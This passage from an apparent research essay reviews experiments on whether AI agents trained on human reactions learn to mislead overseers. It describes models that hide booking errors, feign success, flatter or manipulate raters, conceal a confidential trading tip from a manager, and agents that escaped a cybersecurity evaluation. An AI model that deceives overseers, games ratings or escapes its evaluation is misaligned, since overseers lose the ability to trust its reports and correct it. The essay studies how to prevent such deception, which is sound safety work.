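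When the attribute is reassurance, unwanted changes of this kind are likely to depend on the direction of the rewrite. A model may soften or drop warnings to make a report calmer, but doing so wouldn't help make the report more alarming. Suppose a calm tone alone adds 0.1 to the chance that an overseer continues, and losing the warning about the active fault adds another 0.2. Suppose also that the rewriter drops the warning whenever it makes a report calmer, and can't restore a warning that is missing from the report it is given.

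- Starting from an alarming report, the calm rewrite loses the warning, and the alarming rewrite of that rewrite lacks it too. The difference is 0.1, which is correct.
- Starting from a calm report that contains the warning, the alarming rewrite keeps it and the calm rewrite of that rewrite loses it. The difference is 0.3.

With equal numbers of each, the method would report an effect of 0.2, twice the true effect of tone. The designers could reduce this error by discarding pairs of rewrites that state different facts, but they would still need to decide whether "the fault may recur" and "the fault is likely to recur" make the same assertion. Reber and colleagues accept that judging the quality of a rewrite is ultimately subjective, though they found it fairly easy in practice.

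### Whether facts or phrasing change people's minds

Experiments on persuasion suggest that people respond more to the content of a message than to its tone. Neutral wording would therefore probably leave an agent with much of its power to steer overseers, since it could still choose which facts to omit.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) came closest to testing content and manner separately. American adults described a conspiracy theory they believed, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and discussed it with a version of GPT-4 that argued against it. In the first experiment, with 1,290 people, the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

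| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or arguments | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts and arguments was clearly weaker. In a second experiment, a single tailored message had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation, so the back-and-forth was not essential either.

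This is good evidence that content accounted for most of the effect, but the design limits it in two ways. The AI that could not use facts told more stories and used more metaphors, so its manner changed along with its content. The experiment also could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the standard effect, so it could have missed a moderate effect of tone.

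Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied political persuasion with 76,977 people in the UK, 19 language models and 707 issues. They randomly gave each model one of eight persuasion strategies. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Some strategies based on psychology, such as recasting an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than this basic instruction. Strategies that led models to make more checkable claims were more persuasive, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. Using personal information to tailor the conversation to the listener added less than half a point on average.

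The claims also became less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other strategies. However, false claims did not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told Llama-3.1-405B to make things up, it made more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. They conclude that the inaccuracy was probably a by-product. An overseer who asks for more detail could therefore get a less accurate report, even from an agent that isn't trying to deceive anyone.

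The next experiments changed how quickly the AI could supply information. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared recent models with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters who had chosen the issues and prepared for them. The AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did. It wrote an average of 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half.

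The researchers then limited the AI to human length and speed. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it no longer had an advantage over debaters who had since received extra coaching. Listeners' ratings of the strength of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points, roughly twice as much as their ratings of how well understood they felt. Words expressing conviction didn't explain the AI's advantage.

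The effect may not have come from content. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and listeners were hardly any more likely to suspect a partner of making things up when more of the claims were false. The researchers offer three explanations that they can't distinguish with their data. Each claim may add a little, more claims may give a better chance of including one that suits the listener, or people may take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. If people respond to the number itself, the claims work as a kind of emphasis, and their content hardly matters.

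The short replies in the conspiracy experiment are evidence against the simplest version of this idea. They contained about a third fewer claims than the standard replies but seemed just as effective, although the experiment might have missed a small loss of effect. Perhaps a few relevant facts are enough to persuade someone whose reasons the AI has just read, while a general political argument benefits more from extra claims. An overseer with one specific question seems closer to the conspiracy case.

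Requiring an agent to tell the truth limits some of this. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), language models that were allowed to lie could raise people's belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it. Telling them to use only accurate information made them much worse at raising it. Few true facts support a false theory, so the restriction removes most of the available material. But an agent arguing to continue the migration can truthfully cite the 96,000 intact records. Under an accuracy rule, the agent can't tell the overseer that the damage is minor when it isn't, but it still has plenty of true things to say for either decision.

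These experiments all asked people to sit through a conversation about the disputed topic. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to ordinary use, with 3,160 people assigned to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points.

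The comparison does not isolate manner, because the open conversation differed from the covert arguments in how directly it addressed the policy and how much attention it got, as well as in its openness about its aim. It does suggest that a slant spread thinly over unrelated conversations has little effect on people's politics, which is reassuring about an assistant that an overseer uses all day for other things. The finding applies less well to a report on the migration, since the overseer reads it to make the decision and may have no earlier opinion to fall back on.

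For the three reports, this evidence suggests that neutral wording would remove only the smaller part of the problem, because the agent has more to gain from choosing which true facts to include than from how it phrases them. The designers can't treat that choice as part of a message's manner unless they make the choice themselves.

### Questions that allow the split

Some questions leave the agent almost no choice about which facts to report. If the overseer asks how many records are damaged, the answer is a number. The designers can remove everything else from the reply without losing any of the answer, and can check the number against the records.

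| Question | Can a fixed format hold the whole answer? | Can somebody check it before the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| How many records are damaged? | Yes, a number | Yes, against the records |
| Is the fault still active? | Yes, yes or no | Yes, with a test |
| How likely is the repair to work? | Yes, a probability | No |
| Should the migration continue? | Yes, yes or no | Only if the overseer already knows what matters |
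| What are the main risks of continuing? | No | Only in part |

A fixed format removes manner but doesn't make an answer safe, since Kamenica and Gentzkow's persuader does just as well by sending only a recommendation. A probability is also easy to separate from its wording, but the designers can't check a forecast about a repair that the overseer may never allow. Separating content from manner is therefore most useful for the first two questions, where the format is fixed and the answer can be checked.

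The content of an answer to the question about risks can't be separated from its manner at all, because any answer has to choose which risks are the main ones. Explanations and advice have the same difficulty.

Designers could still use the split between content and manner for part of a report. They could collect the checkable answers in a form, mark anything the agent didn't address as "not stated", and reward the agent for matching the records. The form would also need a space for anything the designers hadn't thought to ask about. They couldn't use a neutral version of the text to determine what the agent should have included there, so they would have to rely on written norms, or on a judge who knows enough about the migration to notice what is missing.

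## What language models do when trained on human responses

Rewarding a report for matching the records and blocking a path are both training proposals. They are of little use unless training on people's reactions makes agents misleading, and they are less useful if a trained model's habits come from something other than its reward.

### Blocking the path in two small games

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, tested path-specific objectives against deception directly. They took their definition from *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, by Ward, Everitt and colleagues (2023), which uses structural causal games. These are causal diagrams with several agents, each with its own decisions and utilities. Agent S deceives agent T about a proposition if

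1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
2. T believes the proposition and it is false, and
3. S does not believe it.

These definitions all refer to behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed it to be false. Intention means roughly what it meant for the migration agent. Cutting the path from S's decision through T's decision to S's utility should therefore rule out deception too, although T may still end up with false beliefs.

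In the first game, S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S defends or retreats, and then T decides whether to attack, which it wants to do only if S is weak. S gets 2 points if T doesn't attack, and 1 point for doing what suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. Suppose T attacks only when S retreats. An honest S averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, while an S that always defends averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9. Under ordinary training, S learned to always defend, so it appeared strong even when it was weak. When the path from S's decision to T's decision was removed, S could gain only the point for doing what suits its type, and it learned to be honest.

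In the second game, T has to guess a number that only S can see. S scores when T guesses correctly, but in one round out of ten it scores more if T guesses the next number up. Under ordinary training, S learned to lie in those rounds. With the path removed, nothing S sent could affect its score, so S learned nothing.

Sahbane and colleagues got a better result in the second game with shielding, in which the agent starts from a policy known to be honest and adopts a higher-scoring one only if a check of every possible situation finds no deception. The agent learned to report the number accurately every time. However, shielding needs an honest policy to start from, and it is impossible to check every situation when reports are in ordinary language. Both games last a single step and have best policies that can be worked out by hand, so the results confirm the mathematics more than they predict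 what a language model would do.

### Training on users' ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when training can reward a model for manipulating the users who rate it. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

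In one setting, a user asks the model to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, and it learned not to. Sometimes it said that the booking had gone through. At other times it asked for more details as if it hadn't tried yet, or suggested that the user reconsider the trip. This is close to the migration, since in both cases a fault is hidden, a person relies on the agent's account of it, and the reward depends on that person's reaction.

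In the other settings, the model learned to encourage drug use or theft when users wanted encouragement, to leave out the drawbacks of a harmful action that a user was considering, and to agree with extreme political views. These behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned similar behaviors.

Not everybody would reward such advice, so the researchers repeated the therapy setting with only a few users who did. Even when these users were 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from their background and gave them harmful encouragement, while treating nearly everyone else properly. Williams and colleagues point out that paid annotators are safer in this respect, because a model usually knows nothing about the individual rating it and can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. An overseer who works with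 the same agent for months is more like a user, since the agent has time to learn what reassures that particular person.

The researchers tried two remedies. The first was to add ordinary safety data, which did little to change the therapy model's behaviour even when it made up three quarters of the training data. It also improved the model's results on safety tests, making the model look safer than it was. The second was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions was consistently best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming false successes, but the model began talking users out of booking instead.

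A path-specific remedy would exclude the user's reaction from the score. The developer could instead score each message against the booking tool's log. The model would then gain nothing by falsely claiming success or talking the user out of the trip. Training would still give it no reason to mention the error unless the score required it. Williams and colleagues did not test this. They list path-specific objectives among the proposed remedies, but say it is unclear whether any of these is sufficient without unrealistic assumptions.

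When the trained therapy model was allowed to write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Written reasoning may not reflect what produced an answer, but this is a poor sign for Anthropic's test of openness, because a model that has a kind explanation for everything it does will rarely find anything to disclose.

### When the evaluator cannot check

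Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had real people judge the results of their experiments in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a language model to score well with a reward model.

In the first task, the language model answered a question about a long text by choosing one of two answers and arguing for it. A person then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Wen and colleagues ran this task with two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and one on general preferences between chatbot replies. In the second task, the model wrote a program, and a person had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people tried only two or three simple tests.

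| Task and reward | Rise in human approval, in points | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models became barely more accurate. They argued for wrong answers more consistently and with more convincing invented evidence, and they wrote tangled programs that passed the few tests people thought to run. When the researchers instead rewarded the models for actually being correct, the models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. That reward does not depend on anyone's beliefs, so it works like the accuracy point in the migration.

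In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examine the code for these experiments. They accept that training on human feedback can reward a model for misleading people, but think faults in the setup inflated the effect. The reward models scored each argument without access to the text it was about. The language model was given only the opening of the text, which in about 87% of cases was too little to determine the answer. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and learned to sound correct instead.

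Chandna and colleagues then repeated the version with the general reward model, using a newer language model, Llama 3.1, and giving both models the whole text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and higher reward no longer came with lower accuracy. When they kept the newer model but cut the text again, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall. The missing text therefore explains why the model failed to improve, but it may not explain everything else about the original result. They did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how convincing people would find the remaining mistakes.

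The migration overseer normally cannot see the records, a limitation that looks like a bug in a training pipeline. The corrected version of the experiment shows the benefit of letting a judge see them. But the language model in the original experiment often didn't know the answer, while the migration agent knows exactly how bad the damage is. The booking experiment is better evidence about the migration agent, since the model there had seen the error and learned to hide it.

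### Later experiments and a deployed product

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two more small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated customers, voters and social-media users. Each audience was 20 characters, played by GPT-4o-mini, who chose between two messages. The models were told to stay truthful, but after training they produced most kinds of misleading or harmful content more often.

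The most striking figure is a 188.6% increase in disinformation in Qwen's social-media posts, from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%. Llama's share fell from 7.78% to 5.53% under the same training method. Misrepresentation in sales pitches rose for both models but stayed below 3%. Real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original model's in 56% of 925 comparisons, so at least some of what the model learned from simulated customers also worked on humans.

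Training can have much larger effects when an evaluator sees only the result. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models a tool that returned correct answers but that they were forbidden to use. Ordinary training raised the tool's use from under 1% to over 99%. But in a role-playing task, ordinary training lowered Qwen3-8B's rate of deception from 69% to 31%, so the direction of the effect depends on which behaviour the reward favours.

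*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) also offers some evidence from a deployed chatbot. Its developers considered training the chatbot directly on predictions of when users would give a thumbs-up, but decided against it. Users often skipped the rating when the chatbot asked a clarifying question and gave one when it eventually produced a concrete answer. They also tended to rate at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The developers kept the predictions as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies. An agent trained on an overseer's ratings could develop the same bias against asking what the overseer needs to know.

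### Cutting the route through a forecast

Raters often have to judge advice before they know how it will turn out. In *RLHS* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues trained chatbots to advise shoppers about products whose features the shoppers could not see. When the reward was a rating given straight after the conversation, a chatbot could score better by making the shopper too optimistic. Ratings rose during training while the shoppers' results got worse. One chatbot said two products had a feature the shopper required, when neither did. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) examines models from these experiments and describes a systematic shift towards indifference to truth.

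To remedy this, Liang and colleagues simulate what happens after the shopper decides and show the result to the rater before asking for a rating. The simulation does not depend on what the chatbot said about the product, so exaggeration cannot make the simulated product better. The chatbot's message can no longer affect the rating through the rater's forecast, but it can still affect it through the purchase and its outcome, because good advice works by changing what people buy.

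In a study with 200 people, one group talked to a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and the other talked to a chatbot trained with simulated outcomes. True utility is 1 if the shopper bought the cheapest suitable product, 0 if they bought nothing, and −1 if they bought an unsuitable product.

| | Immediate ratings | Simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
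| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally until they learned what they had bought. This is good evidence that blocking a path through someone's beliefs can change what a language model tells them, and that satisfaction ratings would not have revealed the problem.

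The method suits shoppers better than overseers. The chatbot's only reward was the rating, whereas the migration agent gets 10 points for continuing the migration, whatever anyone thinks of its report. Liang and colleagues also leave open the route through the decision, which is why the MONA paper objects to the method. Shoppers in the study who bought nothing learned nothing more, so they would not have blamed a chatbot that talked them out of a good purchase. An overseer who stops the migration likewise learns nothing more.

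### Whether the objective belongs to the model

A path-specific objective can prevent only the lies that a model would otherwise have learned from the reward. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) tried to separate the possible causes of a deceptive answer in two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B.

Language models give each possible next word a probability and often pick words at random according to those probabilities, so a false answer doesn't show that the model gave it a higher probability than the true one. Shkolnikov avoided this problem by comparing the probabilities of the truthful and deceptive answers before the model produced either.

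The main experiments reconstruct a scenario that Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn devised in 2023. The prompt casts the model as an automated stock trader that has just traded on a confidential tip about a merger. Its manager, Amy, then asks about the tip. The table gives the rise, in percentage points, in the models' preference for concealing the tip.

| Change to the prompt | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
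| Amy does not know about the tip, instead of already knowing | 33 | 13 |
| The trader's goal is to maximise returns, and concealment protects its gains | 12 | 9 |
| The trader's goal is to maximise returns, and concealment forfeits its gains | 3 | 4 |
| The prompt supplies the tactic of concealment as well as a motive | 48 | 24 |

In the first comparison, the trader kept its gains whatever it told Amy. A causal influence diagram of the scenario would have no path from Amy's beliefs to the stated payoff, so it would show no incentive to influence her. The models were still more inclined to conceal the tip when Amy didn't already know about it. The effect depended heavily on wording. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when "yes" meant admitting the tip, but 8 points for Gemma and 1 for Qwen when "yes" meant denying it.

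The second and third rows test whether the models pursued the goal that the prompt gave the trader. If they did, telling the trader to maximise returns should have made them more honest when concealment cost money, but it made them slightly less honest. Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory because the models did not reliably understand how the payoff worked. The last row suggests that a motive alone causes little concealment compared with a prompt that spells out what to do.

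Shkolnikov concludes that what the recipient knows and the role in the prompt both affect deception, but that no experiment has yet shown a deceptive objective of the model's own. The objective could come from the prompt, from patterns in the training data, or from surrounding software that keeps an agent working until it reaches a set goal. Shkolnikov applies the same reasoning to the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, in which agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation. The evaluation had supplied their goal and other software kept restarting them, so the incident is strong evidence that such agents are dangerous, but not that they have malicious aims of their own.

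The definition of deception in the two small games does not require the objective to be the agent's own, and an overseer who acts on a false report is no better off if the objective behind it came from the prompt. The objective's origin does affect the choice of remedy. A company might train an agent with the overseer's decision blocked, then deploy it with the instruction to finish every migration whatever happens. That instruction could bring back the behaviour the training had avoided, and the training diagram would not show this risk.

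Incentive analysis assumes an agent that picks the best policy for its utility. For language models, it seems to describe what training pushes a model towards better than what a finished model is trying to do. In the trading scenario, the payoffs were only sentences in a prompt, and the models did not follow even the goal they were given. In the work of Williams and colleagues, the ratings changed the model itself, and its behaviour changed as the diagram would predict. The model even treated users differently according to what each of them rewarded. The analysis is therefore still useful to someone who designs the training.

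An agent that has learned to lie may keep lying after the incentive to lie is removed. Suppose earlier training left the migration agent sending the false report nine times out of ten and the plain one otherwise. With the overseer's decision held fixed and no accuracy point, every message scores 5. Training makes a message more likely when it scores above the average, and no message does, so the agent keeps lying. With the accuracy point, the plain report scores 6 against an average of 5.1, and training shifts the agent towards it. If the agent almost never sent a plain report, it would almost never earn the extra point, so the designers would first have to teach it with examples of plain reports.

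Shkolnikov's first comparison could show whether such training had worked. Designers could train two copies of a model on the same reports, one with the overseer's decision blocked and one without, and then vary whether the prompt says the overseer already knows about the damage. If the copy trained with the decision blocked still concealed more from an uninformed overseer, some of its concealment would come from a source that the path-specific objective did not affect.
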